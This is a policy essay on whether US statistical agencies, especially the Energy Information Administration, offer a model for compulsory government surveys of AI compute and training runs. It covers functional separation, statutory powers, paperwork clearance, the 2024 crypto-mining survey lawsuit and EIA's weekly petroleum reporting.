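# Independent Statistical Agencies as Precedents for Compulsory Data Collection on AI

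## What statistical agencies do and what governments lack on AI

A statistical agency is a government body whose main job is to collect data and publish statistics, not to make or enforce policy. The US federal government has 16 recognised statistical agencies and units, according to *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The best known are probably the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, can compel energy companies to report commercial figures they would rather keep private. It must protect the data they submit, and it publishes the results without needing approval from the officials who make energy policy.

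AI companies hold similar figures, such as how many chips they run, how much computing goes into a new model, and how much capacity they expect to have next year. Governments know little of this first-hand, and some legislators want to make the companies report it. EIA is a natural precedent but an awkward one, because AI has far fewer companies than energy and some of the people asking for the data want to act on it when a particular company does something dangerous.

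### Statistics, regulation and intelligence

Regulators also collect company data, but they use it to decide something about the company that sent it, such as whether to grant a licence, approve a price or open an investigation. A statistical agency may ask the same question, but it uses the answers only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups and never deciding anything about an identified person or company. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, state in *Definition of a Federal Statistical Agency* that such data may not be used for administrative, enforcement or regulatory purposes that could affect whoever supplied it.

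An intelligence service is even less like a statistical agency. It collects information about particular people, firms and states, often without their knowledge, and shares it with a small circle of officials. A statistical agency uses forms that anyone can read and publishes the totals.

Functional separation is the rule that officials may not use data collected for statistics to regulate, prosecute or take other action against the respondent, the company or facility that answered the survey. The phrase comes from American privacy debates in the 1970s, which mostly concerned records on people, but the rule also covers businesses.

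Most of the rest of a statistical agency's design depends on this rule. Suppose a refinery must report its stocks every week. The threat of a fine will probably get the form back on time, but it does much less to make the number accurate, because the agency doesn't know what is in the refinery's tanks and many survey questions leave room for judgement about what to count. If an answer could start an investigation, the refinery's lawyers will want to review the form first, and they will choose the narrowest reading of each question they can defend. The refinery has much less reason to skew the number if its answers can't be used that way. Promises of confidentiality also depend on the rule, because they mean little to a company if regulators can see its answers.

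This argument rests on incentives and does not show how large the effect is. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) nonetheless assumes that "nonstatistical activities threaten public trust in the agency". If a department assigns non-statistical work to a statistical agency, the report advises the agency to separate that work from its statistical work, perhaps in a clearly marked office, and to ask the department to move the work elsewhere if separation is unworkable.

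Some statistical collections carry no promise of confidentiality. The National Research Council's *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2013) gives the example of the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which publishes on-time records for named airlines. The Bureau does not promise the airlines confidentiality, and it leaves regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration. A statistical agency can therefore run a programme that exposes individual companies, provided it tells them so clearly from the start.

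An obvious drawback of functional separation is that a statistician who can tell from a survey return that a company is breaking the law may not pass the return to the people who enforce it. Hardly anyone minds this when the return is about gasoline stocks, but plenty of people would mind if the company were training a dangerous AI model, so the energy precedent is weakest in that case.

### How Congress came to create EIA

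The federal government collected energy figures long before it had an agency for the job. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020), a guide for members of Congress, traces the first significant figures, on coal, to the 1830 census. By 1970, eight federal agencies were gathering fuel and energy data, each for its own purposes, such as regulating interstate electricity rates. This was often thought good enough because energy was rarely a major concern of national policy.

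In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States sent Israel emergency aid. Arab oil exporters declared an embargo on 17 October, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The exporters' action cut the world's crude supply by about 7%. The average US crude price rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974, and long lines formed at gas stations. Officials were now allocating fuel and seriously considering gasoline rationing, but they lacked good figures for how much fuel there was. The agencies' published data were usually between a month and a year out of date.

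Much of it also came from the large oil companies, which reported voluntarily. Relying on them made the gap in the data a political problem, because many Americans suspected the same companies of creating the shortage. Stories spread that loaded tankers were waiting offshore for prices to rise. S. David Freeman, who ran an energy policy project at the Ford Foundation, told a Senate committee in February 1974 that there was "a real crisis of confidence about whether the problem is real". He complained that the government had no source for its estimates other than the oil industry.

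Not all of the companies resisted. A Gulf Oil executive told the same committee that the government should be able to compel reports on operations and inventories, because there was no other way to fill the gaps in petroleum data. An Exxon vice president wanted energy figures to be as credible as the official numbers on employment and national output. Neither witness explained the motive at length, but it may have been that companies the public distrusts benefit when someone else vouches for the figures.

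Congress first made the mistake of giving energy data collection to an agency that also regulated the industry. The Federal Energy Administration, created by an act President Nixon signed on 7 May 1974, had wide authority to demand information from anyone in the energy business. The same agency allocated fuel and regulated oil prices, and by September 1976 it had uncovered pricing violations worth $459.1 million, according to *The Federal Energy Administration* (Anders, 1980). It also published forecasts of what various energy policies would achieve, supplying figures for the debate over what to do next.

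In August 1976 Congress amended the Act out of concern about whether the data were objective. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress found that the public interest requires decisions about the nation's energy needs and supplies to rest on "adequate, accurate, comparable, coordinated, and credible energy information". The stated purpose was to ensure that the Federal Energy Administration, other agencies that make energy policy, Congress and the public had such information. The amendments set up an Office of Energy Information and Analysis under a professionally qualified director and separated data collection from the Administration's policy-making.

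Under the U.S. Code, the director's duties included describing who owned and controlled energy resources, analysing consumption by sector and region, and checking whether figures from different sources were comparable. The office also had to have enough engineers, economists and accountants to verify what companies submitted, a requirement that responded directly to the complaint that the federal government had no way to check the industry's figures.

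The office lasted less than nine months in that form. The amendments took effect in January 1977, and that August President Carter, who had promised to combine the scattered energy agencies into one department, signed the Department of Energy Organization Act. The Act transferred the director's functions to the Administrator of a new Energy Information Administration (EIA), which was to run a "central, comprehensive, and unified energy data and information program". Lawson and colleagues report that EIA had a budget of $126.8 million and 359 staff in fiscal year 2020.

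Congress meant the 1976 separation to protect the figures from policy officials, so that the public would believe them. Functional separation has a different aim, which is to protect companies from having their own answers used against them, and the 1976 text does little to achieve it. The first user the text names for the new information system is the Federal Energy Administration "in carrying out its lawful functions", which then included price control. Congress had given companies some protection for trade secrets. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2023) describes a stricter promise, that data given under a pledge will be used exclusively for statistical purposes, as the central tenet of a later statute, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002. An AI agency could in principle protect its figures from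 policy officials without making that promise to companies.

### What anyone measures about AI

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It is usually counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a training run's size in total FLOP. As an invented example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran for 90 days at 40% of that peak. Knowing how many chips a company has does not tell you what it trained on them, or whether it trained anything. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and laws often identify one by the compute it has used.

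Nearly all official statistics on AI measure its use. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about their condition and prospects, including whether they use AI. The share using AI ranged between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was just over 21% for the whole second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper cited by TechInformed.

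These numbers are useful but sensitive to question wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services. It then widened the question to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped. Dror Poleg charts the two wordings as separate lines and warns against reading the jump purely as growth in adoption.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. Census data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 18% around the turn of the year, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Asking people instead of firms gives an even higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey from late 2025 in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. These figures differ because they measure different things,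 not because any of them is wrong. A mandatory survey of AI compute would likely run into similar trouble over definitions, so it may not settle arguments about compute.

The number of businesses that use AI does not show how much they spend on it. In October 2025 the Census Bureau was proposing to drop some details on software spending from its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged the Bureau in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) to keep a software item and add one on AI, covering purchases, subscriptions and systems that companies build for themselves. It also suggested piloting a question on the cost of developing and maintaining internal AI models, including staff time, compute and data. That question would come closer to covering frontier developers' business than anything in the existing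 surveys, but it would still produce dollar totals for the economy or an industry and would not show how large the biggest training runs are. The think tank acknowledges that AI spending may get harder to tell apart from ordinary software spending as vendors build AI into their products.

For chips, data centers and training runs, the public relies mostly on outside estimates. Many of them come from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its data for free. It first tried to count facilities by compiling a list of more than 500 clusters (large groups of AI chips on one site) from news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists of supercomputers. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the list covers 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance as of March 2025.

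That list covered some companies much better than others. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the list captured 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon's cloud division and none of Apple's, along with less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself. Coverage of China was especially poor. Epoch AI hid the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their figures to one significant digit, because it had seen reports that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese sources less open and it did not want to lose its own. Although it had no legal duty of confidentiality, it published less detail to protect its supply of data, much as a statistical agency does.

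Epoch AI has since replaced the list with a database of AI data centers. The database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The way it gets from a photograph to a quantity of compute is ingenious. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, where satellites can see it. Researchers count the units and fans, estimate the cooling capacity of each unit from manufacturers' specifications, and work backwards:

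IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads allow for heat from other equipment and for the power used by server parts other than the AI chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the site's compute. If the chip type has not been disclosed, Epoch infers the likely type from its estimates of the owner's chip purchases.

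Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment sometimes works very well. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size, which they corrected. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method fails on some standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

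Epoch AI estimates the total, including everything the database misses, from sales. It takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. There has been one good chance to check the results, when Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Other makers disclose less, so Epoch AI infers the number of Google's chips largely from the earnings of Google's supplier Broadcom, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei's. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

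All this is much better than what Congress had in January 1974. If a government only wants to know roughly how much AI compute exists and how fast it is growing, a free public estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two may well be enough, and it costs the companies nothing.

Outside estimates are weakest on how the compute is used. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes, but rent them from cloud companies on terms that are often secret. Satellite images can show that a building is drawing power, but not whose model is running there or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers can sometimes work out the compute behind a particular model from the paper that describes it, if the developer publishes enough detail. The case for a compulsory survey would rest mainly on collecting this missing information,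 which is also what companies have the most reason to guard.

### The early argument for government measurement

The argument that governments should do this work themselves predates the current rush of AI legislation. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to help manage the economy, but for AI they convened panels of experts, which was slow and haphazard. Whittlestone and Clark wanted permanent public capacity to measure AI (gather information that reduces uncertainty about it) and to monitor it (repeat the measurements to detect changes).

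Much of their list concerned AI systems already on the market, for example testing whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. They included compute as an early warning because the amount used to develop a language model was closely related to how much good or harm the model might do later. By watching where large amounts of compute were in use, officials could learn who was about to build something powerful. They also proposed tracking what share of the key inputs each company or country controlled, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate.

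Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions in case governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to address. The gap between what companies knew and what governments knew would widen, until a nasty surprise led to hurried and badly informed laws. And other groups, probably with private money, would do the measuring in ways that suited narrow commercial interests. Epoch is an outside group that did step in, as the third prediction expected, but it publishes its methods and its mistakes, which is not what Whittlestone and Clark feared.

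Their proposal is weaker support for a compulsory survey than it first appears. In a footnote, they say they do not want governments to seek privileged access to corporate information, beyond what an ordinary customer could get. Elsewhere they allow that security work might involve companies sharing confidential information privately, but they propose no mandatory return on chips or training runs. A government relying on public information could learn about as much as Epoch has about who controls how much compute.

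They also wanted the people doing the measuring to work closely with the people making policy. One use they had in mind was checking whether deployed systems complied with regulation. They thought the project could easily fail if a government funded a measurement body whose work never informed any decisions. Congress in 1976 had the opposite worry, that nobody would trust figures from the office making the policy. Both worries are reasonable. An agency modeled on EIA protects trust in its figures by keeping its distance from policy, but that distance makes it more likely that the figures won't inform decisions.

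## The legal power to make companies answer

A compulsory EIA form carries a notice that the law requires a reply. Two statutes from the oil crisis create that requirement, and the Justice Department can seek fines in court against companies that don't comply. The White House budget office must also approve the form. If it hasn't, a company can ignore the form without penalty.

### Who must answer

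Congress passed both statutes in 1974 for the Federal Energy Administration, and EIA's Administrator received the powers in 1977. EIA mostly relies on section 772 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers anyone who owns or operates "facilities or business premises" and is engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". They must supply whatever reports, records and data the Administrator prescribes as necessary or appropriate for EIA's work, and explain how they made any projections they supply.

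The Administrator can require written answers under oath. EIA staff may check those answers by inspecting premises, measuring fuel stocks, copying records and questioning people. The Administrator can also subpoena witnesses and documents. If a company defies a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it disobeys the order. The same section directs the Administrator to limit the burden on small businesses.

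Section 796 overlaps with this a good deal. It provides for regular reports from producers, refiners, pipelines and wholesale distributors, and allows written questions to "any person". It defines energy information broadly to include corporate structure, costs, prices, capital investment and assets, as long as they relate directly to energy. Congress meant the section to be temporary, but it moved the expiry date from June 1975 to December 1979 and then removed it in 1978, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

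The phrase "major energy consumption" in section 772 can cover computing, though the section sets no threshold for "major". In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley read the phrase as covering data centers and urged EIA to require annual reports from them. They wanted figures on hourly and peak consumption, prices paid, and how much electricity goes to AI servers rather than ordinary cloud computing. The scope of the phrase is also in question for Form EIA-872, EIA's survey of data center energy use.

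The statute clearly covers a data center's electricity use. It might also cover the number of AI chips on site, since computing equipment accounts for roughly half or more of a data center's power demand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A question about how many FLOP went into a particular model would be much harder to defend, because EIA may only demand data that serve the purposes of an energy law. Developers that rent compute are also harder to reach, because the main duty in section 772 falls on whoever owns or operates the facility, which for most frontier developers means their cloud provider. A separate subsection allows orders to anyone engaged in major energy consumption, and a government lawyer could argue that a developer renting 100,000 chips qualifies, but that argument would be weak. A compulsory survey of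 training runs almost certainly needs its own statute, which should name the companies that rent compute as well as those that own it.

A current dispute over the word "person" shows how much a statute's wording matters. In February 2026 EIA told air permitting agencies in every state, the District of Columbia and five territories to list the backup generators they had permitted. EIA wanted to fill gaps in its survey frame, the list of facilities from which it draws respondents. The attorneys general of ten states and the District objected, in *Comments of the Attorneys General of Maine, California, Colorado, Delaware* (2026), that a state is not a "person" under section 772. They noted that section 796 defines a person as an individual or a business, and that courts presume the word excludes governments. They have an interest in that reading, but it looks sound. An AI agency that wanted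 to check developers' answers against state permits or utility regulators' files could face the same objection unless Congress had extended its power to state agencies.

### Fines and enforcement

The penalties were small from the start. Under section 797 of the U.S. Code, a violation carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500, or a fine of up to $5,000 if it was willful. Congress extended these penalties to section 772 in 1976. According to the conference report, which the State Attorneys General quote, the aim was to keep companies from facing different sanctions depending on which power the agency used.

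Inflation adjustments have since raised the civil maximum to $13,273 (Department of Energy, *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2024). It did not rise in 2026 because the adjustment depends on consumer prices for the previous October, which the government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). The fine for willful violations is still $5,000.

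These amounts add up because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sanctions* (2025) counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A company that refused to answer for a full year could owe up to about $4.8 million in civil penalties. That would worry a small fuel distributor, but a company spending billions of dollars on data centers might well consider it a reasonable price for secrecy.

A court order is the more serious threat to a rich company. The Energy Department can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge can then order the company to answer. EIA cannot enforce compliance alone. The Justice Department brings civil and criminal cases after the Energy Department refers them, although the Energy Department can settle civil penalties itself. In 2025 the Energy Department decided to remove regulations that it thought merely repeated the statute, but it kept the penalties, according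 to its *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act* (2025).

Fines are probably rare, though it is hard to be sure because neither EIA nor the Energy Department appears to publish a count of referrals. When a company doesn't respond, EIA ordinarily sends a letter. The template it prepared for cryptocurrency miners, on Department of Energy letterhead, reminds the company that its reply is overdue and required by law. Such a letter is probably enough for most companies, since answering is easier than arguing. When EIA ran a small voluntary pilot on data center energy use, nine of the 50 facilities it approached responded. The pilot was too small to prove much, but a response rate that low is a poor basis for a national statistic.

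Penalties for not answering can coexist with functional separation. To start a case, EIA only has to tell the Justice Department that a company did not file, without revealing anything the company reported. Penalties for false answers are harder to reconcile with that separation, because proving a return false usually means showing it to a prosecutor.

### Paperwork clearance, step by step

Even if a statute authorizes a survey and sets a fine for not answering, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from OMB, the White House budget office, before it puts the same questions to ten or more persons. The requirement also covers voluntary surveys. Congress wanted to limit the time the public spends filling in government forms.

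The ordinary process runs as follows.

1. The agency drafts the form and estimates the burden, meaning the hours that all respondents together will spend on it.
2. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. The notice asks whether the agency needs the data, whether the burden estimate is accurate, how to improve the questions and how to make answering easier.
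3. The agency revises the form, sends it to OMB with a written justification, and publishes another notice. The public then has 30 days to comment to OMB.
4. OMB decides whether the collection is necessary for the agency's functions and has practical utility. If it approves, it issues a control number, which the agency must print on the form.
5. The approval lasts up to three years. To continue after that, the agency goes through the notices and the review again.

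Nobody can be penalized for ignoring a form that lacks a valid control number, but having one does not give an agency the power to compel answers. In *Steele v. United States* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Act "adds conditions to the collection process" and leaves open whether the agency has authority to demand the information at all. A company can therefore challenge a survey by arguing either that the statute does not cover it or that the agency mishandled the clearance.

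OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, so a statistical agency needs the White House's consent to ask a question, even if it can publish the answers without anyone's approval. Policy can influence that decision. For example, OMB approved the backup generator survey partly to comply with executive orders that EIA had cited, including one on national AI policy.

Agencies can also seek emergency approval, which lasts at most 180 days. The head of an agency can ask OMB to shorten or waive the comment periods, for instance after determining that following the normal process is reasonably likely to cause public harm. OMB can act very quickly. It approved the generator survey the day after EIA asked.

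### Whether clearance is too slow for AI

The two comment periods alone take 90 days. OMB can use up to 60 days for its review, which overlaps with the second comment period, so the formal steps take three to four months. Drafting the survey, testing its questions and reading comments add more time. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the cryptocurrency survey, estimated that the normal process takes several months. A new AI survey would probably take longer, because nobody has yet settled how a government form should define a training run.

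Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act takes several months, so a question written around this year's chips may be out of date by the time a company reads it. But the delay mostly affects new surveys and later redesigns. Once a form has its control number, an agency can collect it every week for three years, as EIA does with petroleum stocks. Small corrections don't take long either. When EIA raised its burden estimate for the generator survey from one hour to five, OMB approved the change the same day. The Act is therefore less of an obstacle to collecting regular figures on compute than to asking developers new questions the week after an accident.

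Agencies can save time with a generic clearance, in which OMB approves a class of small, similar collections in advance and then reviews each one only briefly. Agencies mostly use these clearances for voluntary work such as testing questionnaires. A generic clearance would help an agency write a good AI form, but it is poorly suited to compelling anyone to complete it.

An agency can also skip clearance by running a pilot with nine companies, which is useful for trying out questions. This exception is not much use for a census of frontier developers. There may be fewer than ten of them in the United States, but OMB's regulations presume that a collection aimed at all or most of an industry involves ten or more persons, even when the industry has fewer companies than that.

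Congress could exempt an AI survey from the Act, as it did in 2016 for information that the National Institutes of Health gathers in its research. That would be the simplest way to avoid delay, but it would also remove the stage at which companies point out that a question makes no sense or will take far longer to answer than the agency believes. For a survey with new definitions and few respondents, that advice may justify a three-month wait. A sensible compromise would be to keep the ordinary process for the regular survey and have Congress specify in advance when the agency may ask urgent questions, since EIA's use of the general emergency provision in 2024 went very badly.

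### The cryptocurrency mining survey

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger and earn new coins for it. This uses a lot of electricity, and miners can quickly move their machines to wherever power is cheap. EIA thought mining might account for as much as 2.2% of US electricity consumption, but neither EIA nor the other agencies it consulted could find an authoritative source.

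On 24 January 2024 Joseph DeCarolis, then EIA's Administrator, asked OMB for emergency approval of a monthly survey, Form EIA-862. The request, EIA's *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), gave two main reasons for urgency. Bitcoin's price had risen about 50% in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap was straining the grid across much of the central United States. Together these could push up electricity demand and prices, as had happened in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. EIA planned to survey 82 companies. It estimated that each would need half an hour a month, for a total of 246 hours across all the companies over six months.

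OMB approved the request two days later. EIA sent the forms with a first deadline of 23 February, and on 9 February it opened a 60-day comment period on a three-year version of the survey. Companies had to answer well before they could influence the questions. Tom Emmer, the third-ranking Republican in the House, complained to OMB that emergency approval was for imminent threats to public safety and that bitcoin miners posed none, according to Blockworks' *Emmer says emergency bitcoin miner survey order was an abuse of power*.

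Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, and the trade association Texas Blockchain Council sued on 22 February, the day before the deadline. They argued that EIA and OMB had broken the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. They also accused EIA of giving in to political influence, as Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune.

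EIA promised not to penalize anyone for failing to respond before 25 March and to sequester any returns it received before then. Judge Alan Albright found this insufficient because the promise did not bind the other defendants and he saw no way to enforce it if EIA broke it. On 23 February he issued a temporary restraining order that blocked EIA from collecting the data or requiring the plaintiffs and their members to respond.

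In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), Albright's reasoning dealt mainly with two issues, the first of which was the burden. The government said that half an hour's work was too little to count as harm, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours. After looking at the form, Albright called EIA's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The two figures may not be fully comparable, since the first month of a new survey takes longer than later months and the plaintiffs had an incentive to count generously, but these differences are unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap. Albright treated the plaintiffs' costs as irreparable harm because they could not recover them from the government.

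The other was the emergency. Albright thought the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that EIA's facts "fall far short" of justifying one. He did not go through those facts in detail, but the request had clear weaknesses. The rule requires a finding that harm is reasonably likely, but EIA had written that "we cannot quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm". It had also cited a cold snap already under way, though it planned to publish its results in the second half of the year. The Sierra Club defended the survey as preparation for the following winter. That was a good reason to collect the data, but it left time for the ordinary process.

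EIA quickly gave in, and on 26 February it asked OMB to discontinue the survey (DeCarolis, 2024). OMB agreed the same day. In a settlement filed on 1 March (Texas Blockchain Council, *Notice of Agreement*, 2024), EIA promised to destroy everything it had received and anything that arrived later. It also agreed to publish a new notice, allow 60 days for comments, and consider them before deciding whether to run a survey. The government paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing, and the plaintiffs kept the right to challenge any later survey. Albright closed the case, also on 1 March.

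Judge Albright never decided whether bitcoin mining is "major energy consumption" or whether EIA may compel miners to report. His restraining order, granted a day after the complaint, was only a preliminary judgment, and the closing *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the request for a longer injunction as moot. The case is therefore good evidence about emergency clearance but provides almost no evidence about how far section 772 reaches.

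Later in 2024, EIA announced a second attempt, a provisional survey that would go through public comment, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey Requiring Cryptomining Companies*. EIA used the emergency route again in 2026 for the backup generator survey. The State Attorneys General questioned the urgency of that request too, and noted that EIA had applied for temporary approval of a survey it described as annual.

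The 2024 failure was largely avoidable. If EIA had begun the ordinary process in January, it could probably have had an approved form by the summer. Instead, it sought emergency approval to save a few months and ended up with no data. AI developers can afford at least as many lawyers as bitcoin miners. A developer that dislikes a survey can challenge a careless burden estimate or a weak claim of emergency without disputing the government's right to the information, and it may get the survey stopped within days.

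### The Line of Business programme

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, had earlier fought a much larger group of companies over a compulsory survey and won. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports. In the mid-1970s, it used this power to require several hundred of the largest American manufacturers to break down their sales, costs, profits and assets by line of business.

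The FTC asked because large companies had bought businesses in many unrelated industries, and their published accounts combined the results. A conglomerate that made both bread and telephone equipment reported one profit figure, so economists could not tell which industries were unusually profitable or whether profits were higher where a few companies dominated.

The manufacturers objected that they did not keep their books by product line. Headquarters, research laboratories and advertising serve many products at once, and splitting their costs between lines takes a good deal of guesswork. The manufacturers also feared leaks to competitors and disliked handing the figures to an agency that prosecuted antitrust cases. Congress addressed some of these concerns through the FTC's budget. It barred the Commission from spending money on non-statistical uses of the returns, and from letting anyone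 except its own sworn staff see an individual company's report. This was functional separation inside an enforcement agency, and companies had to trust the agency to keep its statistical work apart from enforcement.

Many of the companies refused to file and went to court. In *In re FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the orders, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Under the appeals court's lenient test, an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. Companies could not refuse because they expected the resulting statistics to be poor. On legal power alone, the ruling is much more encouraging for a compulsory AI survey than the cryptocurrency case.

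The FTC ended the programme despite this victory. Litigation had delayed the data, and the Commission was still publishing figures for the mid-1970s in the 1980s. By then it had new leaders, who doubted that the programme's benefits justified its cost. The last year of data was 1977. The returns still proved useful to the economists David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer, whose well-known study of mergers used them to show that many acquired businesses became less profitable under their new owners.

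The same accounting dispute would arise in an AI survey. A developer runs many small experiments before a large training run, abandons some runs partway and uses the same chips to serve customers. Assigning that compute to particular models is partly a matter of convention, just as dividing the cost of a shared laboratory was. The FTC's experience suggests that a court would probably let an agency impose a convention, but companies could contest it for years, and that delay matters more when the subject is changing fast.

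The FTC's programme was also easy to end because section 6(b) allows special reports without requiring any. The energy statutes give the government less choice. Section 796 of the U.S. Code directs the energy agency to require reports at least every 90 days and lists figures it must publish each quarter, including imports, domestic production and inventories. An administration that lost interest in AI compute could quietly drop a discretionary survey, but it would have to ask Congress to repeal a legal requirement to conduct one.

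## How a survey return becomes a published figure

Every Wednesday at 10:30 a.m. Eastern Time, EIA publishes estimates of the crude oil and fuel that the United States produced, imported, refined and held in storage in the week ending the previous Friday. EIA has published this *Weekly Petroleum Status Report* since April 1979, and financial traders rely on it. Companies have until 5 p.m. on Monday to send in their figures, which leaves EIA less than 42 hours to check them, fill the gaps and estimate national totals. Working this fast makes the weekly figures somewhat less accurate, so EIA also collects similar figures every month from a much larger group of companies and publishes them about two months later.

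### Choosing who reports

EIA draws the samples for its weekly surveys from the respondents to its monthly ones. The monthly surveys cover every refinery, and every importer, pipeline, storage site and fuel plant above a minimum size. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026), its written justification to OMB, sets out the rules for each form. A fuel terminal, for example, must report monthly if it can store at least 50,000 barrels or if it receives or ships fuel by pipeline, tanker or barge. A smaller depot that uses only trucks and trains is exempt. EIA identifies importers from their customs filings.

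EIA chooses the weekly respondents by cut-off sampling rather than at random. For each product and region, it ranks companies by the volume they reported in an earlier period, starts with the largest, and adds companies until the sample covers about 90% of the total. It has used the 90% threshold since April 1982. This method suits an industry in which a few companies handle most of the volume. Of the 290 importers that report monthly, only 105 also have to report weekly. EIA reviews the samples every month because companies open, close, merge and sell sites.

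The respondent numbers below are annual estimates from EIA's clearance notice of April 2026, and the response rates are 2024 averages from the supporting statement.

| Weekly form | Who reports | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-800 | Refineries | 105 | 99.96% |
| EIA-802 | Fuel pipelines | 50 | 98.08% |
| EIA-803 | Crude oil tank farms and pipelines | 95 | 98.08% |
| EIA-804 | Importers | 105 | 100% |
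| EIA-805 | Bulk storage terminals | 790 | 99.88% |
| EIA-806 | Natural gas liquids plants | 180 | 95.23% |
| EIA-809 | Fuel ethanol plants | 150 | 99.92% |

The respondent counts for the seven forms add up to 1,475. EIA gives about 1,200 in a general description of the weekly report, perhaps because it counts each company once, even if the company files several forms. The 17 weekly, monthly and annual petroleum surveys together cost the government about $5.1 million a year. EIA estimates that companies spend 176,071 hours a year on them, or roughly an hour and a half per return.

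Response rates this high owe a lot to the legal duty to answer. The same industry responds much less readily when EIA's requests are voluntary. In 2025 EIA wanted to test whether refineries could report leaded and unleaded aviation gasoline separately. It identified four eligible respondents, sent them several emails and followed up by phone, but only one took part. That respondent said its records could not provide the split. A legal duty to answer would have produced more replies, but it would not have changed how the company keeps its records.

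Forms also go out of date. The weekly import form lists countries of origin, and by 2026 the list matched trade so poorly that companies were putting most of their imports under "Other". EIA proposed replacing five countries, including China and Thailand, with five others, including Guyana and Kazakhstan. A list of AI chip models would probably need updating more often than a list of countries.

In the same clearance request, EIA proposed a standby form on storage capacity, which it would use only in an emergency or if the market changed sharply, probably once every three to five years. Getting a form approved in advance avoids the problem that ended the cryptocurrency survey, because the agency can send the form out in a crisis without first having to persuade a judge that the crisis exists. But the agency has to predict which questions it will need, which is harder for AI accidents than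 for oil storage.

### From Monday's returns to a national total

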